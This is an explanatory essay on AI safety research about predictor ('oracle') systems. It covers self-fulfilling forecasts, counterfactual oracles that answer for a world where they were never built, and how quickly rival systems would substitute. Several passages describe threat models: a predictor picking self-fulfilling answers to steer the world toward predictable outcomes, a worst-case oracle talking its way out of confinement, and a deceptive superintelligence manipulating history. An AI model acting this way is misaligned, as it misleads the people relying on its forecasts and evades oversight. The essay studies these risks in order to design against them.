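# Predicting a world in which the AI system was never built

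## Why ask a predictor about a world without itself

In AI safety research, a predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and takes no other action. Older texts call it an oracle. Someone might ask it how likely a drug is to pass its trials, or how likely a certain kind of chip is to run short next year. The design appeals to researchers because a system that only reports what it expects would seem to gain little from the behavior that makes goal-directed AI worrying, such as gathering power or resisting shutdown.

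People act on a predictor's answers, so a forecast can help cause the event it describes. For example, if enough buyers read that chips may run short, they order early and make a shortage more likely. One proposed remedy is to have the predictor answer for an imagined world that its answer cannot affect. In one version, this is a world where nobody ever built the predictor.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

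The chip shortage can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If nobody publishes a forecast, the shortage has a 20% chance. If a trusted predictor publishes a probability p, buyers stockpile, the more so the higher p is, and the chance becomes

0.2 + 0.5p

Suppose the predictor publishes a forecast of 20%, which was correct until its release. The release raises the chance to 30%. An updated forecast of 30% raises it to 35%, and a forecast of 35% raises it to 37.5%. Each update halves the remaining distance to 40%, and a forecast of 40% leaves the chance at 40%. A forecast that is still correct after people have read it and reacted is called a self-consistent forecast, or fixed point. The only one here is p = 0.4, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

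Half of that 40% comes from the announcement. A prediction that comes true because someone announced it is self-fulfilling, and social scientists debated such predictions long before AI researchers did. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who doubted in 1928 that a public forecast of social events could be correct at all. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered with a theorem of Brouwer's. In this simple setting, the theorem implies that if the resulting probability changes continuously with the announced one, at least one announced probability will equal the probability that results. Machine-learning researchers now use the term performative prediction. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists other names for much the same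 thing, including reflexivity in economics and Goodhart's law in policy.

If the curve has a break, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a government releases emergency stocks whenever the published chance of a shortage is 30% or higher, and that the true chance is 5% if it releases them and 40% if it doesn't. Every forecast below 30% is then too low and every forecast of 30% or more is too high, so none is self-consistent.

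Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, scoring a predictor on accuracy need not lead to it. A common score is the squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with a shortage counting as 1 and no shortage as 0. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected error. In the shortage example, the true chance q depends on the forecast p, and the expected error q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is 0.2 + 0.1p. The self-consistent forecast of 40% therefore has an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 0% lowers it to 0.20, but a shortage would still have a 20% chance of happening, so a buyer who trusted the forecast would be badly misled. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on making predictors compete, describes this as the usual situation. When forecasts affect outcomes, the ones that score best tend not to be accurate once published,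 and the score favours pushing outcomes towards extremes.

### When several forecasts would come true

The straight line in the shortage example allows only one fixed point, but other reactions allow more. Suppose buyers ignore any forecast below 50%, leaving the chance of a shortage at 20%, and panic at any forecast of 50% or more, raising the chance to 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are then both self-consistent. A predictor that must publish a correct number has to publish one of these, and the one it publishes determines how likely the shortage is.

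Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 would scare off money and effort and make that forecast accurate, while announcing 0.9 would attract them and make that forecast accurate instead. A forecast of 0.8 would also be accurate but unstable, since a slightly higher or lower announcement would lead later updates towards 0.9 or 0.1. The founder's question does not determine which of these to report. In Heitzig's view, choosing one is an act, and a capable system could learn to influence the outcome through whatever rule it uses to choose.

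Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between self-consistent forecasts. When a forecast p is self-consistent, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), so in the panic version of the shortage the error is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. A system that had learned to minimise this error would do better by announcing the shortage and thereby causing it. For the founder, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected error of 0.09, so accuracy does not separate ruin from success. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system looking for the most accurate forecast has an incentive to steer towards highly predictable worlds, which are not necessarily good ones, because living humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

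People can make a forecast come true even if they dislike it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a stock that a trusted model predicts will fall. Shareholders as a group would prefer it to rise, but each one who reads the forecast is better off selling. Similarly, each chip buyer who expects a shortage benefits from stockpiling, and together they cause the shortage.

Instructing the predictor to choose whichever answer is better for humanity does not help much either. Hudson and Treutlein (2023) point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that somebody would then have to specify what "better" means, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building a predictor instead of an agent.

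We don't yet know how likely any of this is in practice. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model's predictions don't influence the historical text it is trained on. Training therefore doesn't push the model either to account for its influence or to ignore it, and what it does once people start acting on its answers depends on how it generalises. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that such pressure can come from outside the training step, for instance when developers train many models and keep the ones whose forecasts turned out best. I read these as arguments about what could go wrong, and they matter most for a predictor that many people trust.

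### Answering for a baseline

Hudson and Treutlein argue that a predictor should ideally ignore the consequences of its answer when forming it. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as fixed, so there is only one valid answer. They call this property consequence-blindness, and admit that nobody knows how to train for it reliably. One way to approach it is to ask what would happen in a specified imaginary situation, the baseline, where the answer has no effect, instead of what will happen in the real world.

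A baseline needs a null action, which is whatever we assume happens instead of the predictor giving its answer. Silence is the obvious choice, and in the shortage example it yields 20%. Hudson and Treutlein consider replacing the predictor with a much simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. If this simpler predictor always gave 10%, buyers would react to that, and the baseline answer would be 0.2 + 0.05, or 25%. Each null action yields a unique answer that the predictor can't influence. The people who specify the null action now make the choice, and others can at least inspect it.

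Three baselines matter most here:

- In the hidden-answer world, the predictor exists and runs, but nobody reads this particular answer.
- In the never-built world, nobody created this particular system, while everyone else remains free to build theirs.
- In the no-AI world, no powerful AI system exists and nobody can build one.

The hidden-answer world is closest to reality, but one reason to remove the whole system instead is that hiding a single answer excludes little of the system's influence. Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators who did not get their answer would ask again, perhaps in other words. A company that never saw the shortage forecast might ask the same predictor whether chip prices will rise, then stockpile because of the answer. The predictor would still influence the market, which the baseline was meant to prevent. Removing the whole system rules out these repeat questions,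 along with every earlier answer through which the system had already changed the market.

Another reason is that it would be strange for people to own a powerful predictor and decline to look at its output. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model given evidence that everyone ignored it might explain this by inferring that a deceptive AI had already taken control. A world that never had the predictor needs no such explanation, though it raises the question of why nobody built it.

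All three baselines have the same drawback. A prediction can be correct about the baseline world but wrong about the world its readers live in. In the shortage example, the predictor gives a 20% chance of a shortage in a world where it stays silent. When people publish that figure, buyers react, and the real chance is 30%.

### Where the idea comes from

The absent AI entered the literature as a baseline for measuring an AI's impact. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wanted to keep a powerful AI from changing the world more than its task required, by subtracting a penalty for impact from the value it pursues. They measured impact against a world in which the AI is "never successfully turned on". To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire and through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking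 it. The penalty then depends on how much the world given a successful start differs from the world given a blocked signal. They made no forecasts with this baseline, and it differs from a world in which the AI was never built because the idle machine still exists. They mention a weakness of the baseline in a footnote, which is that people whose machine failed to start would probably just try again.

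Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the absent influence into a way of asking questions. They assumed the worst about the predictor, treating it as an arbitrarily intelligent system that would talk its way out of confinement if that paid. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The system produces an answer.
2. With some small probability an erasure occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the system according to its accuracy.
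3. In all other cases the system shuts down with no reward, and only afterwards do people read the answer.

Since only erased answers earn reward, and an erased answer cannot influence anybody, the predictor does best by reporting what it should expect if its answer is erased. For the shortage, the expected squared error after an erasure is (p − 0.2)² + 0.16, which is lowest only at p = 20%, so the predictor no longer gains anything by announcing 0%. This setup adds a training procedure to the hidden-answer world, and the results of a toy experiment with invented company profits matched the algebra.

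Hudson and Treutlein then went from hiding the predictor's answer to asking about a world where the predictor does not exist. They point out that people in that world would still want forecasts, so they would have a strong incentive to build another predictor and ask it instead. Making all predictors impossible removes this incentive, but it also makes the world much less like the real one. In their example, such a world might still contain useful research on AI safety, but it would not contain good policies for delaying advanced AI.

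Hubinger and colleagues reached the strict version differently, under the heading "Worlds without predictors". They begin with a world where nobody sees the model's output. To make that less bizarre, they suggest that people commit in advance to using a random number generator to decide when to ignore the output. They remain dissatisfied because other predictors could still make a model's answer depend on itself, and they conclude that one probably has to ask about a world with no powerful AI at all. Both papers treat the never-built world, where rivals can still build AI, more or less as a step toward something stricter, so it has received little attention in its own right.

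### Scientist AI

The best-known current programme to build a predictor of this kind is Scientist AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would help scientists and serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance of harm from actions that other AI systems propose.

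That paper recognises that a purely predictive system might get to choose among self-fulfilling answers, and it proposes counterfactual questions as one defence. The executive summary mentions a simulated world in which the system "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world", but the passage that develops the idea concerns output without influence, where people delete the answer immediately or take some predefined action in its place. Those are null actions in a world that still contains the system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also warn that if the imagined situation flatly contradicts what the system has learned, the situation has probability zero. The calculation then divides by zero and any answer fits the training objective, so the system would again be free to choose.

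The programme has since changed its approach. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the system during training how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. In the shortage example, the system would learn the whole formula linking its answer to the probability of a shortage: 20% if it answers 0%, 45% if it answers 50%, and 70% if it answers 100%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by treating a released prediction as an outside action, whose effects the predictor can forecast but whose results never feed back into its training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the reason for this separation with a Brazilian World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to be right. A system that gains nothing from being right later has no such incentive.

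A separate layer of ordinary software, the scaffold, chooses what to publish. It looks for a number that would still be the predictor's estimate after release. If there are several, it selects one by written rules that outsiders can audit. If there are none, it can use the number that comes closest. In the shortage example, it would publish 40%. The design still uses silence as the baseline for a safety check. The guardrail compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it releases nothing, and withholds the answer when releasing it would add too much risk.

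Heitzig goes further and rejects the counterfactual question. It assumes that nobody will read the answer, which anyone who reads the answer knows is false and already knew when asking. He proposes reporting a range instead. In a case like the shortage, the range runs from 20%, the chance with no forecast, to 40%, the fixed point that repeated updating would reach. Whichever value in that range readers act on, the resulting chance stays within it, so the system doesn't have to choose one.

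The objection is a good one against anyone who treats the 20% as a forecast of the real world. But the 20%, the silent baseline, depends only on the state of the chip market, while arriving at 40% or the upper end of the range requires knowing the 0.5 in the formula, which is how strongly buyers would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem, and Heitzig lists it among his own open problems, because only the forecast actually made can be compared with an outcome.

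## Deciding what "never built" removes, and when

Anyone who wants a forecast for a never-built world has to write down the premise. "Suppose nobody had built this system" leaves open how much of the system is missing, from what date and for what reason, and whether people in the imagined world know that it might have existed. Different answers lead to different forecasts. The predictor has to fill any gaps in the premise, which restores some of the discretion that a baseline should remove.

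### How much goes, and from what date

"Never built" could remove as little as one running copy of the system, but that would change almost nothing. Companies run a popular model as many identical copies, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require that their predictor keep no memory between questions, so its answer depends only on the question. A chip buyer who can't reach one copy can get the same forecast from another.

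Removing the trained model removes every copy of it, but the developer still has the data, code and computers, and could train a similar model. Removing the product leaves buyers with nowhere to look up a forecast, whichever model would have produced it, though the developer may still use the model privately, for example to time its own chip orders. Removing the developer's whole line of models also removes the model's predecessors, years of published forecasts and any effects those forecasts had on the market. It also removes some of the text the predictor learned from, because earlier predictive models have probably influenced part of the training data, as Hubinger and colleagues note.

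The more a premise removes, the harder it is to say where the removal stops. Hudson and Treutlein could not find a clean definition of an oracle. Existing software already makes self-fulfilling forecasts, as in a stock-market flash crash, and people inflate asset bubbles without any machine. This problem is greatest for the no-AI world, which has to exclude systems that nobody can list in advance. A never-built premise can name the removed systems, for instance one model and its four predecessors, which leaves less to interpret than a phrase like "systems of this kind".

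The divergence date determines how much of real history the imagined world keeps. With a date last week, the imagined chip market includes all the orders the developer has placed and all the forecasts it has published. With a date five years ago, it includes neither, but the two worlds have had five years to diverge. For the system to be "never built", the date has to fall before the developer finishes it and, on a strict reading, before work on it begins.

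For a predictor trained on text, the date of the newest training document matters too. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only about the period between that date and the completion of the model. The training documents don't cover that period, so a premise about it can't contradict them. But by then the developer has collected its data and probably bought its chips, so a divergence date this late leaves most of the project's side effects in place. An earlier date removes them but contradicts some of the training documents.

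### Why it is missing, and who knows

A decision not to build the system usually has causes, such as high costs, new regulation or scarce chips, that may also affect the forecast, whereas a switch can fail for reasons unrelated to the rest of the world. If the premise gives no reason for the decision, the predictor has to supply one.

How a model explains something it is told depends on what else it knows. Evan Hubinger and colleagues imagine telling a model that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might guess that he went home to his family, but one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake, because earthquakes are among the few things that even a very good predictor would not have foreseen.

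The same reasoning could spoil the chip forecast. If the predictor has data showing that its developer had the money, staff and contracts to build it, ordinary reasons for its absence look unlikely and disasters become more likely explanations. An earthquake that wrecked the main chip factories would explain the absence, but it would also make a shortage almost certain. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruined chip factories and broken supply chains as premises for worlds with little AI. Those premises may suit a question about safety research, but they would make a chip forecast useless.

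People in the imagined world may also react to the absence itself. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that designers whose machine failed to start when it almost certainly should have would begin to doubt their probability estimates. Hubinger and colleagues worry that people who witness something wildly improbable would conclude that they are living in a simulation and change their behavior. As a precaution, Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box, to keep people from seeing whether it is running rather than to confine it. The two worlds then differ only through what the AI decides, not through its presence.

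For a forecast, the equivalent is that buyers in the imagined world shouldn't learn that a forecast was due and never came. Heitzig's construction is weaker on this point because he takes his no-information baseline from how people react to a refusal to answer. Buyers who hear that a trusted predictor has declined to comment on the chip supply may well infer something from that. In a never-built world, there is no predictor that could refuse, although people may know about a cancelled project, and the chip makers who were counting on its orders certainly would.

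### The shortage question under three specifications

In the real world, with no forecast published, the shortage has a 20% chance of happening. Suppose six of those 20 percentage points come from the developer's orders for the chips that train and run the predictor and, for now, that no rival buys chips in the developer's place.

- **A failed switch.** On the day of its first launch, a random fault keeps the finished predictor from starting, and it stays off all year. Only a few engineers know. The developer has already placed its orders, so the chance of a shortage is 20%.
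- **A decision not to build.** Two years earlier, the founders fall out over something unrelated to chips and announce that they are dropping the project. They never place the orders, and the chance is 14%.
- **An unexplained absence.** The premise gives no date and no reason. The predictor treats the absence as a clue, infers that chip manufacturing has probably progressed slowly, and arrives at 39%.

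Each of these is a fair reading of "without the predictor", and someone who saw only the percentage could not tell which one produced it. The first two figures follow directly from the assumptions. The 39% depends on how the predictor infers the causes of its own absence.

### A switch that almost never fails

The failed switch comes from Armstrong and Levinstein. They call a successful start signal X and one blocked by the unstable gas not-X, and their baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given not-X. They want X to be almost certain, since people who have built an AI will want to use it. In principle, the baseline is still well defined when not-X is very unlikely, because the probability of a future given not-X doesn't depend on how likely not-X was, as long as it was possible. A gas that blocks one signal in a billion defines the baseline as exactly as a gas that blocks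 half of them.

The gas has another advantage, which matters more for forecasting. Because it is random, it blocks the signal as often in a boom as in a slump, so a blocked signal is no evidence about the chip market. Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and that someone interested in what X causes, as opposed to what X reveals, might prefer a different kind of "if". With a random gas, the difference hardly matters. The random number that Hubinger and colleagues would use to decide when people ignore an answer works in the same way. They worry, however, that a model can only go by what it observes, and may assign a higher probability to tampering with the generator when exactly the convenient number comes up.

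Building a machine changes the world a lot, even if the machine is never switched on. By the day the signal fails, the developer has spent years hiring engineers and buying chips, rivals have hurried to keep up, and chip makers have planned for the demand. All of this happens whether or not the signal gets through, so it cancels out when Armstrong and Levinstein compare the two cases. That suits their purpose of penalising an AI only for what it does after it starts.

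For many forecasting questions, it may be enough to assume that the system's switch fails on the day of the first launch and stays off. A predictor can't publish anything before it runs, so this assumption already removes every forecast the system would have made. The never-built premise also removes the project around the system, including its orders, its effect on rivals, and any preparations people made because they expected the system. Someone who only wants to keep a forecast from influencing itself has little need to remove the project too. Removing it is useful if the question is how the chip market would look without the AI project, or if the project's existence had become a reason to buy chips.

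Research on low-impact AI, which tries to limit an AI's side effects, has a vocabulary for such choices. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, compare three baselines for an agent that acts step by step:

- The **initial-state** baseline is the world exactly as it was when the agent started, however much time has passed since.
- The **initial-inaction** baseline is the world that would have developed from that starting point if the agent had done nothing at all. Naiff and Goel place Armstrong and Levinstein's "never turned on" here, together with a system that only ever outputs an empty string.
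- The **future-inaction** baseline is the world that would develop from the present if the agent did nothing from now on.

Each of these baselines has a known fault. An agent that tries to stay close to the initial state has a reason to stop everyone else from changing the world, which Naiff and Goel call interference. Under initial inaction, an agent that has already changed something has a reason to reverse it, even if people have since come to depend on the change, which is known as the offsetting problem. Under future inaction, stopping can do harm. For example, a self-driving car that does nothing halfway through a bend will crash.

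Interference and offsetting arise only when a system pushes the real world towards its baseline, which a predictor doesn't do. The initial state is no use as a baseline for forecasting, because it freezes the chip market at its starting point. Harmful stopping is still a problem. If buyers have relied on weekly chip forecasts for three years, a world where the forecasts stop tomorrow includes the shock of losing them, and some buyers will stockpile in response. In a never-built world, buyers never came to rely on the forecasts, so there is no such shock. This is a good argument for an early divergence date when a system is already in wide use.

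Naiff and Goel also point out that asking what happens if an agent does nothing from now on is a causal question, whereas asking what would have happened if it had never acted is a counterfactual one, because the agent did act. Assuming that the AI system was never built is counterfactual in the same way, and building the system has left traces throughout the predictor's data.

### News about the world, or a change to it

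A calculation can use the statement "the AI system was not built" in two ways. Conditioning treats the statement as evidence and revises every belief that the evidence bears on. Intervention changes that one fact and leaves its causes unchanged. A full counterfactual is an intervention that first takes account of what actually happened.

Suppose that fast and slow progress in chip manufacturing were equally likely. Fast progress makes chips cheap, so the developer would build the predictor with probability 0.9 if progress was fast and 0.3 if it was slow. In the real world, the developer built it. Out of 1,000 possible histories, progress is fast in 500, and the developer builds the predictor in 450 of those and not in the other 50. Progress is slow in the remaining 500, and the developer builds it in 150 of those and not in the other 350.

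Conditioning on "not built" selects the 400 histories without the system, and so treats its absence as evidence that chips were expensive. Progress is fast in only 50 of those histories, so the probability of fast progress is 50/400, or 0.125.

An intervention that ignores what really happened keeps all 1,000 histories and deletes the system from each one that has it. Chip progress came before the system, so deleting the system doesn't change it, and the probability of fast progress stays at 0.5.

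The full counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the background from what was observed. The developer did build the system, which leaves 600 histories, and progress is fast in 450 of them.
2. Change one fact, by deleting the system from all 600.
3. Predict forward from there. Fast progress has a probability of 450/600, or 0.75.

If the chance of a shortage is 10% after fast progress and 50% after slow progress, the choice of method has a large effect on the forecast:

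| Method | Chance of fast progress | Chance of a shortage | Same, without the developer's own orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on "not built" | 0.125 | 45% | 39% |
| Intervention that ignores the real outcome | 0.5 | 30% | 24% |
| Full counterfactual | 0.75 | 20% | 14% |

Conditioning gives the 39% for the unexplained absence, and the full counterfactual gives the 14% for the founders' quarrel. For Armstrong and Levinstein's gas, conditioning alone gives 0.75, because the gas acts only in the 600 histories where there is a system to switch on and blocks the same share of signals whether progress was fast or slow.

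The full counterfactual is normally the right choice for a baseline that should resemble the real world, because the baseline's readers live in a world where the developer did build the system. Conditioning instead describes what worlds without such a system tend to be like. The plain intervention would suit someone planning before they knew whether the project would succeed. The methods' predictions differ less when the predictor has good direct evidence. With years of figures on chip production, for example, it would learn little more about chip progress from the fact that one company built one AI system. The predictions differ most over causes that nobody measures well, such as investors' confidence.

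The full counterfactual also keeps chance events from real history. In a structural causal model, the framework that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Inferring the background means updating the noise as well as the causes. If a drought cut chip production last summer, the imagined world has the same drought, unless the AI system caused it.

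*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the hidden-answer world with a "twin network", a diagram that shows the real and imagined worlds side by side. The predictor's answer affects only the real half, and its score comes from the imagined half. A never-built version of the diagram would have to split much earlier, at the decision to build, so both halves would include chip progress up to that point.

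All of this requires knowing the direction of causation, which statistics alone may not reveal. The same 1,000 histories would arise if the developer's orders paid for new factories, so that progress was fast in 75% of histories with the system and in 12.5% of those without. Deleting the system would then slow chip progress. If the predictor has observed only that the developer built the system, the plain intervention and the full counterfactual now both give fast progress a probability of 0.125. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues mention a trivial case of the same ambiguity, in which their models can't tell whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. For the chip market, dates and contracts could help, since factories that opened before the developer placed any orders can't be the result of those orders.

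LawZero's design has an easier task because it intervenes on the answer rather than on the system's existence. Treating an answer as evidence would also be a mistake there. As Heitzig notes, a system may treat its own report as the product of earlier causes, such as its parameters, and would then draw conclusions about those causes from the report. Setting the answer by intervention avoids this and, according to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gives a single well-defined probability without a search for a fixed point. Their causal models also rule out any influence of a released answer on the data behind it, so the data contain no effects of the answer to account for. But building the system did affect the data, through news reports, job advertisements and chip prices.

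### When the premise contradicts the data

Conditioning on a premise means dividing by its probability, so the answer is undefined when that probability is zero, as the 2025 plan for Scientist AI warned. A predictor that has read thousands of pages about its own launch may well assign probability zero to "This system was never built."

A premise that is merely very improbable causes a different problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would record most training text as claims by a source, so a news story enters the data as "this newspaper reported a launch" and not as "the launch happened". The story then no longer rules out the premise, since every reporter might have been wrong. The probability exists again, but conditioning on the premise now gives a world in which many people described a system that wasn't there. A chip forecast for that world is not much use. Hubinger and colleagues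 list ways a model might interpret a premise about the past that contradicts its data. It might treat the premise as a question about an alternative history, as intended, but it might also treat the text as fiction or as a sign that a deceptive superintelligence manipulated the past.

An intervention doesn't divide by the probability of the premise, so it still gives an answer when that probability is zero. It replaces the rule that determines whether the developer builds the system, then recalculates everything that follows. In the imagined world, nobody writes the news stories about the launch, because the launch never happened. This works only if the predictor treats the stories as consequences of the launch, since stories kept as fixed facts would still contradict the premise that the system was never built.

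### Existence as evidence

Even if a predictor had been given no text about itself, its own existence might still be evidence against the premise that it was never built. Hubinger and colleagues raise this as a problem for questions about the past. A model may have information about its size, its architecture, and the amount of data it was trained on, and it may treat these as fixed facts that every imagined history has to match. Whatever premise people give it, it would then fill in events that end with its own creation.

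In the shortage example, suppose the premise is that the founders cancel the project in March. A predictor that takes its own existence as given might add that they reconcile in June, or that a rival buys the plans. By autumn the system is running and its forecasts are moving the chip market, so the answer again depends on itself. A reader given only a percentage could not tell that this had happened.

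Asking only about the time before the model's completion doesn't fully solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the completion date could vary across imagined histories, and that the model may lack information about how long its own development took, so its predictions could include it too early. They think this might be tolerable if the resulting prophecies are self-fulfilling only in the imagined world, but prophecies that would be self-fulfilling in many worlds, including the real one, could still be dangerous.

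One response is to build a predictor that doesn't know it exists. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer this on safety grounds, but they expect it to be hard, since a model might work out its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Such a predictor would also lose some legitimate evidence, such as the fact that the developer built the system, which the 0.75 in the worked example depends on. A full counterfactual uses that fact in the first step, as evidence that chip progress was fast, and must discard it before the second. Hubinger and colleagues describe the error of keeping it to the end. A good forecast gives some probability to the founders making up in June, but the predictor's existence in the real world is no reason to treat that as certain.

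## Estimating who else would have built a similar system

In the founders' quarrel example, the estimated chance of a shortage was 14%, assuming that no rival buys chips in the missing developer's place. A rival probably would, since other developers are still free to build similar systems. A substitute system is another developer's AI that does the missing system's work, and the forecast depends heavily on when the first one appears.

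### The demand that stays behind

Hudson and Treutlein attribute many of the difficulties with removing a predictor to the demand for forecasts that would then go unmet. When somebody asks the predictor whether there will be a chip shortage, the question is evidence that people want a machine's answer. The predictor should therefore expect people in a world without it to look for one elsewhere.

Finding a replacement takes much less time than building one. If the premise removes only the newest model, the developer's previous model is still on sale, and many buyers will settle for it from the first day. If it removes the developer's whole line, buyers will turn to a competitor. Somebody has to build a replacement only if nothing comparable exists, and how long that takes depends on how far along rival developers were. Hudson and Treutlein give no dates for when a replacement would arrive,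 but a forecast for a particular year needs at least a probability for each possible date.

### A simple waiting-time model

The simplest model treats the substitute's arrival as random, with the same chance in every month however long people have already waited. If the mean wait is m months, the chance that no substitute has appeared after t months is

e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. With a mean wait of six months, the chance of having no substitute is 61% after three months and 13.5% after twelve. Half of all waits end within 4.2 months, because a few very long ones pull the mean up.

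The expected time without a substitute in the first year is m(1 − e^(−12/m)) months, or about 5.2 months when m is six. A substitute is expected to exist for the other 6.8 months, which moves the 14% back towards 20% if its developer buys as many chips.

The wait for a substitute starts on the day the missing system would have launched, which may be years after the divergence date. The older the system is, the more likely it is that the never-built world has a substitute by now. If buyers have followed the system's weekly forecasts for three years, the chance that the never-built world still has no substitute is e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

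When several rivals could build a similar system, the first one tends to arrive sooner. If three independent rivals would each take 18 months on average, the first would take six months on average. But AI developers aren't independent. They buy from the same chip makers and read the same papers, so a delay or a breakthrough tends to reach many of them at once. Some have also begun training their own systems before the missing system's launch date, and those systems launch more or less on schedule.

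These complications can leave the mean at six months and still change the forecast:

| Assumption | No substitute after 3 months | No substitute after 12 months | Months without one in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrival, mean of six months | 61% | 13.5% | 5.2 |
| One rival, certain to launch at six months | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Even odds of a one-month mean and an eleven-month mean | 41% | 17% | 4.2 |

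The last row suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether the rivals have already worked out the crucial method. If they have, a substitute comes almost at once; otherwise, they are all stuck on the same problem. Under this assumption, the chance of still having no substitute after two years is 5.6%, compared with 1.8% if a substitute simply arrives at random.

### How quickly developers match each other

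The best public evidence on the mean wait comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain takes roughly four months.

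OpenAI caught up with Fable 5.2 in eight days, not the four months or so that the 169 might suggest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and Epoch AI found the two roughly level. The 169 was a poor guide to what OpenAI had in preparation because it belonged to a model that OpenAI had already released and was replacing.

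In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that are easy to confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking, so estimating when a substitute would arrive requires a separate forecast of the forward-looking gap.

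Leads at the top are usually short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Those figures are for models, and a developer sometimes overtakes itself, as OpenAI did when o1 followed o1-mini, so the typical wait for a different developer's model is probably longer than seven weeks.

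Another estimate comes from how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models overall. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in a study of earlier years. The test was lenient, since an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months if scores rise by 14 points a year. The same scores therefore give estimates from four to seven months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and leading developers hold back some of their best models.

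Newer estimates of the lag vary by skill. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September. According to HeadTopics (2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka mostly finds lags of two to six months, with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1.

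The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the skill. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, whereas Time's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported in 2024 that the same model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. A constant monthly chance of arrival is also only a rough approximation, because the lag changes over time, ranging from 2.2 to 9.8 months in yaroslavvb's chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

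None of these benchmarks tests forecasts of the chip market. As a rough guide, a mean wait of two months for a substitute seems reasonable if the system has close competitors, six months if only open-weight developers are trying to match it, and twelve if it is as far ahead as GPT-4 was. The first year would then include, on average, 2.0, 5.2 or 7.6 months without a substitute.

### How the absence changes the rivals

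All these lags come from a world where the leading systems existed and rivals could learn from them. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes how followers catch up as researchers gossip and change employers. A first success also shows competitors that something is possible, and they work hard to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months.

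Followers can also train on the leader's answers, which people in the field loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power make up much, but not all, of the difference.

If the system had never been built, rivals could not have copied it or trained on its answers, so the lag observed in the real world probably underestimates how long they would have taken to match it. The error is small when rivals could have learned from other comparable systems, and larger when the missing system was alone in the lead. GPT-4 led for a year, but without it the world would probably have waited longer than that for something as good.

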